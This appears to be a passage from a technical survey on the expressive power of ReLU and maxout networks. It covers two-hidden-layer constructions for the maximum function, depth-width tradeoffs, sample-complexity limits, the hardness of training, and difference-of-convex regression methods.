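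The maximum of five numbers was the first real test of the conjecture, because the tournament needs three hidden layers for five numbers but only two for four. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Better neural network expressivity* (2025) with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers. They then used that network as a building block to compute the maximum of n numbers with ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers.

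Rueß and colleagues then reached twelve numbers by computer search. Their candidates have the form

max(sum of k pairwise maxima, sum of k other pairwise maxima),

in which the first layer computes the pairwise maxima and the second compares the two sums. They averaged each candidate over all orderings of the inputs. Since the result is symmetric, it is enough to check it on sorted inputs, where each pairwise maximum is simply one of the inputs. Finding the coefficients then amounts to solving a system of linear equations in exact fractions. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different solutions for five to eight numbers. Their system for eight numbers had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns.

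In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, settled the question. Two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of any number of inputs and therefore, by Wang and Sun's theorem, for every piecewise-linear function of any number of inputs. Their proof uses blocks of the form

max(c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + max(a₂·x, b₂·x) + …),

which take two layers. For each n, they combine n! · 2ⁿ⁻² such blocks, with signs, into a function that differs from the maximum of n numbers only by a weighted sum of maxima of at most n − 1 linear functions. By induction, two layers are enough for those too. Claude Code wrote a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

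The blocks bend in many places where the maximum does not, and these bends cancel in the sum, which is unavoidable. In *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement*, Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025) studied networks whose units may bend only where two inputs are equal. Under that restriction, the maximum of five numbers needs three hidden layers, and the number of layers needed for the maximum of n numbers grows without limit as n increases.

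For six numbers, one can check the cancellation by hand. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) places the inputs at the corners of a hexagon. The first layer computes the maxima along the six edges and the six short diagonals. Twelve times the overall maximum then equals twice the sum of the edge maxima, plus 21 absolute values of combinations of the pairwise maxima, minus 18 other such absolute values. The resulting network has 17 ReLU units in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second.

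### The weights must be fractions

The two-layer theorem relies on fractional weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that networks with integer weights need ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the argument in 2025 to weights whose denominators are powers of a fixed integer. If a prime p does not divide that integer, the network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers.

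The common denominator of the weights in a two-layer network for the maximum of n numbers must therefore be divisible by every prime whose square is less than n. For n = 785, the number of pieces Wang and Sun's theorem allows for a 28 × 28 image, these are the nine primes from 2 to 23, and their product is 223,092,870. Once n reaches 10, the denominator must be divisible by 3. Floating-point numbers have powers of two as denominators, so a two-layer network with floating-point weights can only approximate the maximum of ten or more numbers, even without rounding errors in the arithmetic.

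A network can also keep integer weights and compute a multiple of the maximum. Cheng (2026) proves in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that for the maximum of six numbers, the smallest multiple a two-layer integer network can compute is 2. For seven numbers it is either 2 or 6, but which is an open problem.

### What the second layer saves and costs

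A network with fewer layers needs wider ones to compute the same function. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers needs about n²/8 units in the wider one to compute the maximum of n numbers.

1. **Find three special inputs.** A theorem of Mantel's about triangles in graphs guarantees three inputs such that every first-layer unit also depends on at least one input outside the three.
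2. **Switch off the first layer.** Set all the other inputs to very large negative values. Each first-layer unit is then always on or always off, whatever the three inputs do between 0 and 1, so the first layer is affine.
3. **Reach a contradiction.** What remains is a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

Repeating this argument layer by layer gives bounds for deeper networks. For example, with three hidden layers, some layer must have at least 0.1 · n^(4/3) units when n ≥ 65,536.

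For 785 numbers, Safran's bound requires more than 76,000 units in one of the two layers. The tournament has 2,366 units in total across ten layers.

The known two-layer networks are much larger than the lower bound. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit network for the maximum of n numbers. Its first layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units, which is close to the minimum, but its second layer has 2^O(n log n) units, more than exponentially many in n. This general construction can be far from optimal. For six numbers, it uses 22 units in the first layer and 315,872 in the second, whereas Myrisiotis's network uses 17 and 41.

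The width needed in the second layer is unknown, and Zimmermann gives no lower bound on it that grows with n. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, examines the three known constructions that work for every n and notes that none is known to have a total size polynomial in n. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues therefore settles how many layers exact representation takes, but leaves open whether two layers are ever practical for large n.

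### Folding the input

With more layers, a network can reuse its pieces. Let g(x) = −max(−2x, 2x − 2), a two-piece unit with its sign reversed. On [0, 1], its graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output of g into another copy of g gives two tents, and m copies in a row give 2ᵐ⁻¹ tents. Write g_s for the result of s copies. Then

x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ

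joins 2ᵐ + 1 equally spaced points on the graph of x² by straight lines. At x = 1/2, for example, g₁ is 1 and all later terms are 0, so the sum is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, as it should be.

To approximate ‖x‖² in ten dimensions, apply this to each coordinate and subtract a constant that halves the error. Each layer has ten folding units with two pieces each and one more affine function that carries the running total. The table compares how many affine functions the three arrangements need:

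| Permitted error | One unit, at least | Ten units in one layer | Folding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 120 | 84 (4 layers) |
| 0.0001 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,120 | 147 (7 layers) |
| 0.000001 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 11,190 | 231 (11 layers) |

Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many pieces in the ten units, but only three or four more layers in the folding network.

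The four-layer folding network has 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 10¹². For maxout networks in general, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* proves that L layers of d units with k pieces each can produce at least k^(L + d − 1) regions, which grows exponentially with L. The number of regions in ReLU networks also grows exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width, according to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026). With two inputs, one layer of 40 ReLU units has at most 821 regions, while five layers of eight units can have more than 2.4 million.

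These regions are not independent, because the folding network has only 84 affine functions to adjust and changing one changes a vast number of regions at once. The network suits x² because the corrections in x² repeat at every scale, and an arbitrary function has no such pattern. Depth still helps in the worst case, but by less. With W adjustable numbers, a deep ReLU network can produce every labelling of roughly W² points, compared with W log W for a single layer. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed in 2020 that very deep networks can make full use of this capacity. For the worst smooth function of ten inputs, dividing the error by 100 then multiplies the required number of weights by about 10⁵ instead of 10¹⁰.

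Gu, Yang and Zhou proved in 2026 that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate any maxout network of comparable size. Its feed-forward layers compute the affine functions, and its attention layers approximate the maxima. Attention outputs a weighted average, and the weights can depend exponentially on the values being averaged. If z₁, …, zₖ are the values of k affine functions and zⱼ has a weight proportional to e^(βzⱼ), the average falls short of the largest value by at most (ln k)/β. For twelve affine functions and an error of at most 0.001, a β of about 2,500 is enough. The approximation is never exact, because every value keeps some weight, but increasing β makes the error as small as desired. Transformers can therefore approximate every continuous function that maxout networks can, and the number of regions again grows exponentially with depth.

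### Narrow networks

A network can also be narrow if it has enough layers. A ReLU network with d + 2 units per layer can compute the same function as a two-unit network with k pieces per unit. In each layer, d units carry the input forward unchanged, one holds a running maximum, and one stores the value of h₁ once it is finished. Adding a large constant keeps a stored value positive on the compact set, so a ReLU unit passes it on unaltered, and the next layer subtracts the constant. Each layer compares the running maximum s with one new piece ℓ, using max(s, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(s − ℓ). h₁ is complete after k − 1 layers, and h₂ after another k − 1.

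The network has 2k − 2 hidden layers, so its depth grows with the number of pieces. For ‖x‖² with ten inputs, it is better to compute the ten 12-piece units one after another and keep a running total. This takes 110 layers of twelve ReLU units, or 1,320 units in total, compared with 111 units in a single wide layer.

Hanin and Sellke proved in 2017 that d + 1 is the minimum number of units per layer needed to approximate every continuous function of d inputs on a compact set. Their networks compute a long chain of maxima and minima of affine functions, which requires storing only one running value. With d units or fewer per layer, the network's level sets, on which its value is constant, always extend to infinity or to the edge of the domain. Such a network cannot approximate a bowl, whose level sets are closed curves or surfaces.

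### Activation functions that hold the complexity

ReLU and max-of-affine networks of fixed size are not universal, but the activation function mentioned in the first section is so intricate that a single unit is universal for functions of one input. One such function σ for the interval [0, 1] can be built by numbering all polynomials with rational coefficients p₁, p₂, p₃, … and setting σ(x + 2n) = p_n(x) for every x in [0, 1], with straight lines filling the gaps between these stretches. For any ε > 0, every continuous function on [0, 1] is within ε of some polynomial p_n, so a single unit σ(x + 2n) approximates it, and only n depends on the function and on ε.

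Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of d variables on the cube can be written using only sums and one-variable functions, and that the number of one-variable functions needed depends only on d. In 1999, Maiorov and Pinkus used this theorem to construct a smooth, increasing σ that makes networks with two hidden layers of fixed size universal.

The activation function need not look strange, since even the sine can label points. Suppose we want sin(wx) to be positive at some of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and negative at the others. We can choose w to be π times a whole number that ends in 1. The next digit to the left is 0 if the value at 0.1 should be positive and 1 if it should be negative, the digit after that does the same for 0.01, and so on. For the signs plus, minus, plus, w is 101π, and the sine is positive at 0.1, negative at 0.01 and positive at 0.001. The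 network has only one adjustable number, w, however many points there are, but the whole number that multiplies π needs one more digit for each point added.

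## Finding the weights from data

All the constructions so far derive the weights from a known function f. In most applications f is unknown, and the only information about it is n samples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ equal to f(xᵢ) plus noise. The samples may contain too little information to determine f. Even if they contain enough, finding weights that fit them may take too much computation. A faster computer does not make up for missing information, and using more samples usually increases the computation needed.

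### How many samples the worst case requires

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube, the noise has variance 1, and an estimate's error is its average squared difference from f at a new random input. As Balázs notes, Charles Stone showed in 1982 that the fastest rate any method can guarantee for every such f is an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)).

The rate comes from balancing two errors. If we cut the cube into small cubes of side s, each holds about n·s^d samples, and we can estimate f in each small cube by the average output there. Within a small cube, f varies by about s, which adds a squared error of about s². The noise adds about 1/(n·s^d). The two errors are equal when s^(2+d) = 1/n, and both are then n^(−2/(2+d)). Other methods cannot do much better, because f may have a bump of height about s in each small cube, pointing up or down, and at this scale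 the samples are too noisy to show which.

For functions with bounded second derivatives, the best rate is n^(−4/(4+d)). Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01, which is a typical error of 0.1, takes this many samples:

| Inputs d | Lipschitz functions | Bounded second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10⁷ | 32,000 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 10⁷ |

These numbers apply to every method, so no way of training a two-unit network can avoid them. Noise accounts for only part of the samples needed. With ten inputs and no noise, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 10¹⁰ samples for the worst Lipschitz function, because n points in a ten-dimensional cube are about n^(−1/10) apart.

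The number of inputs matters less if the data occupy a set with fewer dimensions. Balázs's rate depends on an intrinsic dimension, which measures how many balls it takes to cover the data within a ball of twice their radius. For 784 inputs that fill their cube, the formula gives 10⁷⁸⁶ samples. If the same images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, it would give 10¹².

### Small networks that samples cannot find

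The worst Lipschitz functions are also hard to approximate, so one might hope to need far fewer samples when a small network represents f. For polynomials, that hope is justified: m noise-free samples determine a polynomial of one variable with m coefficients. It fails for two-unit networks, as a simple pair of units shows:

h₁(x) = max(ε, ‖x − c‖_∞), h₂(x) = ‖x − c‖_∞.

The difference h₁ − h₂ is a pyramid of height ε above the point c and 0 outside a cube of side 2ε. The max-norm is the maximum of 2d affine functions, so h₁ has 2d + 1 pieces and h₂ has 2d. With ten inputs, the two units have 41 affine functions in total, with 451 adjustable numbers.

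The unit cube has room for (1/(2ε))^d such cubes side by side. If there are fewer samples than cubes, some cube contains no sample. The function could have a pyramid there pointing up, a pyramid pointing down (with the two units swapped), or no pyramid, and every sample would be 0 in each case. Any method's output is wrong by at least ε for at least one of these functions. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, guaranteeing a smaller error takes at least 5¹⁰ samples, or about 9.8 million. If the pyramids may have slope 10 instead of 1, it takes at least 50¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶. Choosing each sample point based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results are all 0.

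Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this for ReLU networks. They consider functions that networks with W weights can approximate with uniform error W^(−α) for every W, so a large α means that small networks are enough. If a sample were as useful as a weight, n samples would give an error of n^(−α). Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best guaranteed error is n^(−β) with β at most 1/d, however large α is. For networks with at most L ≥ 3 layers of weights, all of bounded size, the exact value is

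β = (1/d) · α / (⌊L/2⌋ + α),

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take ten inputs, three layers and α = 1. A network with ten weights then achieves an error of 0.1, but β is 1/20, so finding such an approximation from samples takes about 10²⁰ of them, ignoring constants. If the number of layers is unlimited, β is 0, and the guaranteed error does not shrink like any power of n.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives a lower bound on the number of samples, with no unknown constants. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and weights between −2 and 2, reaching a uniform error of 1/1024 takes more than 10¹⁶⁰ samples. In a one-input example, a network trained on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) had an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19.

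Average error is much easier to control, because a narrow pyramid hardly affects it. The pyramid of height 0.1 in ten dimensions fills about one ten-millionth of the cube. Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some method achieves a rate β close to 1/2 for the root-mean-square error when α is large, whatever the number of inputs, and that no method exceeds 3/2. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowers that limit to 1/2 + 1/d for d inputs. With ten inputs, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 therefore requires at least about 2,200 samples, ignoring constants, however small the approximating network is. The older limit gave a minimum of about 22, and a method with rate 1/2 uses 10,000.

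The achievable rates account only for the number of samples a method uses. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that a method can reach these rates and still take far too long to run.

### Why an exact fit is hard to compute

With adequate samples, finding the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on them is still hard, even for one unit with two pieces. Such a fit can encode the partition problem, which is to decide whether given positive numbers w₁, …, w_d can be divided into two groups with equal sums. The partition problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

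To turn the partition problem into a fitting problem, let e_j be the point with 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, and take these 2d + 3 samples:

- the output is 0 at the origin,
- the output is w_j at e_j and at −e_j, for every j,
- the output is 0 at (1, …, 1) and at (−1, …, −1).

If the numbers w₁, …, w_d can be split into two groups with equal sums, let s_j be 1 if w_j is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. Then the absolute value |s₁w₁x₁ + … + s_d w_d x_d|, which is a unit with two pieces, fits every sample. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the unit |3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃| fits all nine samples.

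Conversely, suppose a unit max(ℓ, ℓ′) fits every sample. One piece, say ℓ, is 0 at the origin, and ℓ′ is at most 0 there. Neither piece can equal w_j at both e_j and −e_j, because it would then also equal w_j at the origin, halfway between them. So ℓ equals w_j at exactly one of the two points, and its slope in direction j is either w_j or −w_j. At (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1), ℓ takes opposite values, and neither can be above 0, so both are 0. The slopes of ℓ therefore add up to zero, and their signs divide the numbers w_j into two groups with equal sums.

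Subtracting a one-piece unit from a two-piece unit gives another two-piece unit. Fitting h₁ − h₂ with a prescribed number of pieces in each unit is therefore already NP-hard when h₁ has two pieces and h₂ has one. This holds even for deciding whether a perfect fit exists, so no polynomial-time method can always come within any constant factor of the smallest error unless P = NP.

The argument uses many inputs, but a polynomial-time method exists if d and k are both fixed. It starts by choosing, for each sample, which piece of h₁ and which piece of h₂ is the largest there. With these choices fixed, the network's outputs are linear in the weights, and so are the conditions that the chosen pieces are the largest. Minimising the squared error is then a convex problem that standard software solves. The method tries every possible choice and keeps the best fit, but there are too many choices for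 this to be practical. If each unit has two pieces, it separates the samples with a hyperplane. A line can separate 100 points in the plane in at most 4,951 ways, so two units have up to about 24.5 million combinations. With ten inputs, the same number of points gives up to about 3 × 10²⁶.

### Hardness results for ReLU networks

Most published hardness results concern ReLU units, and each covers a particular problem. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that minimizing the squared error of a single ReLU unit is NP-hard, even approximately. For two ReLU units, minimizing it is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

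Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that having few inputs does not make the problem easy. With only two inputs, deciding whether a sum of ReLU units can fit the samples exactly is NP-hard if the number of units may grow with the data. Their proof uses functions shaped like a levee, a long flat-topped ridge across the plane. With t = x₂ − s·x₁, the levee is a combination of four ReLU units, and also the two-unit network

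max(0, t + 2, 2t) − max(0, t + 1, 2t),

which equals 1 for t between −1 and 1 and falls to 0 at t = −2 and t = 2. Froese and Hertrich place samples so that any exact fit with four bending lines must be a levee in one of finitely many directions. The direction encodes a discrete choice, and further samples turn a logical puzzle into conditions on these choices.

They also prove that having few units does not remove the dependence on d. Even for four ReLU units and a perfect fit, the exponent of n in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles. If a perfect fit exists and the network's function is convex, their algorithm takes time exponential in k²d but only polynomial in the size of the data. They expect the hardness results to extend easily to maxout units, but do not carry out the extension.

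Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for training fixed-size ReLU networks in which every hidden unit feeds into only one other unit. When they wrote, it was an open question whether such an algorithm exists for all fixed-size ReLU networks. They also show how to replace any fixed-size architecture with a larger one of the same depth that their algorithm can train and that can compute every function the original can.

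Training can also become harder when weights of different layers multiply each other. The best weights may then be irrational, and the problem can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *Why ReLU?* that this extra difficulty disappears when the weights have limited precision, as they do on a computer. Training deep networks of ReLU or other piecewise-linear units is then NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but solutions are quick to check. The two-unit network never has this extra difficulty, because once we fix which pieces are largest, the best weights solve a system of linear equations and are therefore fractions of moderate length.

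Finding the smallest network for a function can be hard even when the function is known exactly. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that minimising the number of units in a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard for any fixed number of inputs, including one. But for a two-unit network with one input, counting the upward and downward kinks gives the minimum size directly.

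All these results concern worst-case data and an output of a prescribed form. Froese and Hertrich note that one can often avoid them by assuming more about the data or allowing a different kind of output. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) gives an algorithm that fits the maximum of k affine functions in time polynomial in the number of inputs, but the running time also includes a factor of 2^m, where m is of order (k/ε)^⌈log₂ k⌉. For four pieces and ε = 0.1, m is about 1,600 if we ignore constants. Three more recent methods fit differences of convex functions or close relatives of them, and each relaxes the problem in a different way.

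### Difference-of-convex regression

Siahkamari, Gangrade and colleagues (2020), in *Piecewise Linear Regression via a Difference of Convex Functions*, avoid the search over choices by giving each unit n pieces, one for every sample. Sample i belongs to the i-th piece of each unit from the start. The unknowns for each sample are the network's output ŷᵢ, the value zᵢ of h₂, and the slopes aᵢ and bᵢ of the i-th pieces of h₁ and h₂. The i-th piece must be the largest at xᵢ, which means that

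ŷᵢ + zᵢ ≥ ŷⱼ + zⱼ + aⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) and zᵢ ≥ zⱼ + bⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

for all i and j. These conditions are linear, so minimising the squared error is a convex problem with no false minima.

With so many pieces, the network could reproduce the noise exactly, so Siahkamari and colleagues add a penalty on steep slopes, proportional to the largest value of ‖aᵢ‖₁ + ‖bᵢ‖₁ over all samples, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. To set its strength, they split the inputs in half and compute how far the average of a function with penalty 1 can differ between the halves. The larger this difference, the more easily such functions fit noise.

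The guarantee assumes that f and the noise are bounded and that f is a difference of two convex functions whose slopes, measured in the same way, add up to at most a constant L. The squared error then exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most a term of order (n/d)^(−2/(d+4)), up to a logarithm, plus a term of order 1/√n. With ten inputs, the first term falls to 0.01 at about 10¹⁵ samples.

With the limit L fixed, the best possible rate is n^(−4/(d+4)) up to logarithms, the same as for functions with bounded second derivatives. Reaching it would mean about 10⁷ samples instead of 10¹⁵. Siahkamari and colleagues conclude that their own rate is close to the best possible because they compare it with n^(−2/(d+2)), the benchmark for the class of all Lipschitz functions. That benchmark comes from functions with bumps that become narrower as n grows while keeping the same slope. Like the zigzag with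 many teeth, these bumps can only be split into ever steeper convex functions, so they eventually violate any fixed L. Siahkamari and colleagues suspect that using fewer than n pieces would improve their rate, but the problem would then no longer be convex.

The computation also limits the method to small datasets. With 1,000 samples and ten inputs, there are 42,001 unknowns and about two million inequalities. The worst-case time grows like d²n⁵, so doubling the number of samples multiplies that time by 32, although the paper reports that solvers are much faster in practice.

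In one test, they generated 50 noisy samples of

sin(πt) + t², where t = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d,

with Gaussian inputs, and measured the error on 5,000 new points. Their method had a lower error than neural networks, nearest neighbours and adaptive splines, and its lead widened as d increased. The target makes high dimensions easier than they usually are, since it depends on the inputs only through the single number t, which has the same distribution for every d. On real datasets with at most 1,000 samples and 100 inputs, the method did about as well as the alternatives on some and better on others. The penalty strength from the theory smoothed the fits too much, so the authors chose a weaker one by cross-validation, that is, by testing each candidate on held-out samples.

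### Delta-convex fitting

Balázs's method fits the earlier maximum of cones to data, but allows each cone to tilt. The cone with its tip at the centre p is

b_p + u_p·(x − p) + v_p‖x − p‖,

where the number b_p, the slopes u_p and the steepness v_p are adjustable. Functions of this form are differences of convex functions, which Balázs calls delta-convex. With the max-norm and cones that open downwards, the max-min split turns the result into a two-unit network, possibly with many more pieces.

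Cones are used instead of two plain units to limit the size of the weights. If f has Lipschitz constant λ, the cones need slopes of order λ at any accuracy, whereas the slopes in the paraboloid formula grow as the error shrinks. Balázs's proof requires a fixed limit on the slopes, so it does not cover plain differences of max-of-affine units unless f is smooth.

The method has three steps:

1. **Choose the centres.** Start with any sample input and repeatedly add the one farthest from all the centres chosen so far. Stop when the number of centres K reaches a limit that depends on how well they cover the data and never exceeds n^(d/(d+2)). For 4,096 samples and eight inputs, that is at most about 776 centres.
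2. **Solve a convex problem.** Assign each sample to its nearest centre and fit each cone to its own samples. The only conditions are that each cone is the largest at its own centre and that no slope exceeds a common bound, which is itself penalised. A further penalty, with strength θ₂, applies to the sum of all squared slopes.
3. **Refine.** Starting from this solution, minimise the error of the actual maximum of the cones, with similar penalties. This problem is not convex, so the result is only a local minimum, but the penalised error never rises.

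Balázs proves that, up to a factor of d² and at most eight factors of ln n, the squared error is of order n^(−2/(2+d)), the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions. The method doesn't require knowing λ, and the rate improves accordingly if the data have a smaller intrinsic dimension. The guarantee describes how the error falls as n grows, but not how large it is in practice. With 4,096 samples and eight inputs, n^(−2/(2+d)) is 0.19, but the eighth power of ln n is about 23 million.

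The guarantee also holds without the refinement, but the refinement greatly improved predictions in experiments. Balázs tested the method on three public datasets of 8,192 samples: a record of computer activity with 12 inputs, and two simulations of a robot arm with eight inputs and different amounts of noise. Training used 1,024 to 4,096 samples, with 20 repetitions. Without the refinement, the solution to the convex problem predicted worse than ordinary linear regression. With it, the best variants, which subtract one maximum of cones from another, nearly always did at least as well as nearest neighbours and kernel regression. They often came close to random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which are standard methods for such data.

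The exception was the computer-activity data under one way of scaling the inputs. There the first step chose fewer centres, and the penalty θ₂ was too strong for them. A penalty weaker by a factor of n fixed this, but made the method fit noise in the robot-arm data, especially in the noisier set. The theorem allows both settings, so the user has to tune θ₂. Training took about five minutes for 4,096 samples of the robot-arm data.

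### Block gradient descent for two units

Kanj and Lee (2026), in *Locally Near Optimal Piecewise Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, fit the two-unit network with a small number of pieces chosen in advance. Their method alternates between updating h₁ and h₂. For each piece of h₁, it finds the samples where that piece is the largest, averages (output − yᵢ)·(xᵢ, 1) over them, and subtracts the average from the piece's weights. The last entry of the average updates the constant. The method then updates h₂ the same way, but adds the average instead of subtracting it. The step size needs no tuning, and for fixed k the computation per round grows in proportion to nd.

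The result of training depends on the starting weights. A piece changes only while it is the largest at some sample. For example, suppose the inputs lie in [−1, 1] and h₂ starts as max(0, 4x − 20). The second piece is at most −16 on this interval, so h₂ stays affine there unless the first piece falls below the second. While h₂ is affine, the network can only fit convex functions, so it cannot closely approximate sin(πx).

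Kanj and Lee prove that a good start leads to the right answer under the following conditions:

- **The target.** f is itself a two-unit network with k pieces per unit, the slopes within each unit differ by at least κ, and every piece is the largest with at least a certain probability.
- **The inputs.** They are centred, vary equally in all directions, rarely take extreme values and do not cluster around any hyperplane. Gaussian inputs qualify.
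- **The overlap.** The second unit cuts up every region of the first, and vice versa. No part may hold more than a fraction 1/k^r of its region's probability, for some r above 1/2.
- **The start.** The initial weights lie within κρ of the true ones. When all pieces are about equally likely, ρ shrinks roughly like k^(−11/4), so the permitted distance is about 27 times smaller for ten pieces than for three.

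The error in the weights then falls by a constant factor in each round, down to a level set by the noise. This requires a number of samples proportional to d and polynomial in k. With n samples, the final squared error is of order σ²dk/n up to a logarithm, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten inputs, three pieces per unit and σ = 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes about 3,000 samples if we ignore constants, compared with 10¹² for the worst Lipschitz function. It takes far fewer samples because the first condition reduces the unknown function to 66 numbers.

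The overlap condition excludes every function of one input with k ≥ 2. With one input, two units create at most 2k − 1 regions, so at least one of the k regions of h₁ lies entirely inside a region of h₂. The approximation to sin(πx) with two pieces per unit is an example. With many inputs and random weights, the condition usually holds.

To choose starting weights, Kanj and Lee first look for the few directions in which f varies. They compute the averages of yx and of y(xxᵀ − I), where xxᵀ is the table of all pairwise products of the inputs and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For Gaussian inputs, both averages involve only directions spanned by the slopes. The method then draws random weights within these directions, improves each candidate with a few rounds of updates and keeps the best. Its running time includes a term that grows exponentially with k.

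The authors conjecture that this search succeeds with a number of samples proportional to d, as an earlier proof by Ghosh and colleagues established for a single unit. That proof uses the convexity of a single unit, and a simple example shows why this matters. Let

f(x) = max(x₁, …, x_k) + min(x₁, …, x_k),

which is a two-unit network with k pieces per unit, since the minimum is −max(−x₁, …, −x_k). Changing the sign of x changes the sign of f, so for Gaussian inputs the average of y(xxᵀ − I) is zero. The average of yx is 2/k in each of the first k coordinates and 0 in the others, which is a single direction. The slopes span k directions, and the averages carry no information about the other k − 1. For k ≥ 3, f meets the conditions on the slopes, the probabilities and the overlap, so the difficulty lies in the search for a start. The conjecture must therefore exclude functions like this one,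 or the search must find the directions in another way. Kanj and Lee mention an alternative that estimates the gradient of f at many points.

Finding a good starting estimate is also the main difficulty in fitting a single unit. Kim, Bahmani and Lee (2021), in *Max-Linear Regression by Scalable and Guaranteed Convex Programming*, fit one unit without constant terms by solving a linear program. A unit is a convex function of its weights, so a limit on how far it may exceed the samples on average is a convex condition. Among all weights that meet this condition, the program chooses those that go furthest in a direction computed from an initial estimate. In all their experiments, that estimate was the true weights with a small perturbation. They report that earlier methods for finding a starting estimate took time exponential in the number of inputs, and later ones took time exponential in k.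 Their condition is not convex for two units, because subtracting h₂ makes the output concave in the weights of h₂.

Kanj and Lee tested the complete method, including the search, on random two-unit networks with 50 to 70 inputs. Once the number of random candidates passed a threshold, the method recovered the true weights. In another experiment, with three pieces per unit and slight noise, the number of samples needed for an accurate fit grew in proportion to d, as the theorem predicts. That experiment ran for 72 hours on a server. On small real datasets with fewer than 100 inputs and at most four pieces per unit, the method was about as accurate as the difference-of-convex regression of Siahkamari and colleagues and took much less computation. It was also more accurate than nearest neighbours, adaptive splines and ReLU networks, although those networks had only four units per layer.

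## Predicting at points outside the data

A small error on the samples does not guarantee a small error elsewhere. With n pieces per unit, two units can match any labels on n distinct points, including labels drawn at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that they will predict well at other points.

### Fitting any labels with two units

Let x₁, …, xₙ be distinct points with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and let

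h₁(x) = the maximum over i of c(2xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²) + yᵢ,

h₂(x) = the maximum over i of c(2xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖²),

where c is at least (yⱼ − yᵢ)/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² for every pair of different points. This is the earlier paraboloid formula with arbitrary labels in place of the values of f. To see that it fits the labels, complete the square: 2xᵢ·x − ‖xᵢ‖² equals ‖x‖² − ‖x − xᵢ‖².

1. **The second unit.** At x = xⱼ, the i-th piece of h₂ equals c‖xⱼ‖² − c‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖². The largest is the j-th, so h₂(xⱼ) = c‖xⱼ‖².
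2. **The first unit.** The i-th piece of h₁ equals c‖xⱼ‖² + yᵢ − c‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖². The j-th equals c‖xⱼ‖² + yⱼ, and no other piece exceeds it because c‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² is at least yᵢ − yⱼ.
3. **The difference.** Hence h₁(xⱼ) − h₂(xⱼ) = yⱼ for every j.

For the points 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 0, c = 1 is large enough, and

h₁(x) = max(0, 2x, 4x − 4), h₂(x) = max(0, 2x − 1, 4x − 4).

At x = 0 both units are 0, so the output is 0. At x = 1 they are 2 and 1, which gives 1, and at x = 2 they are both 4, which gives 0. Between these points, the output rises to 1 at x = 1/2, stays at 1 until x = 3/2, and falls back to 0 at x = 2.

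As c grows, the steps between plateaus become steeper, and the network outputs the label of the nearest sample almost everywhere. Suppose the true function is 0 and each label is noise, 1 or −1 with equal probability. The network then matches every label but has a squared error of about 1 against the true function at nearly every new point, however many samples there are. The constant function 0 would have no error at new points, even though it misses every label by 1.

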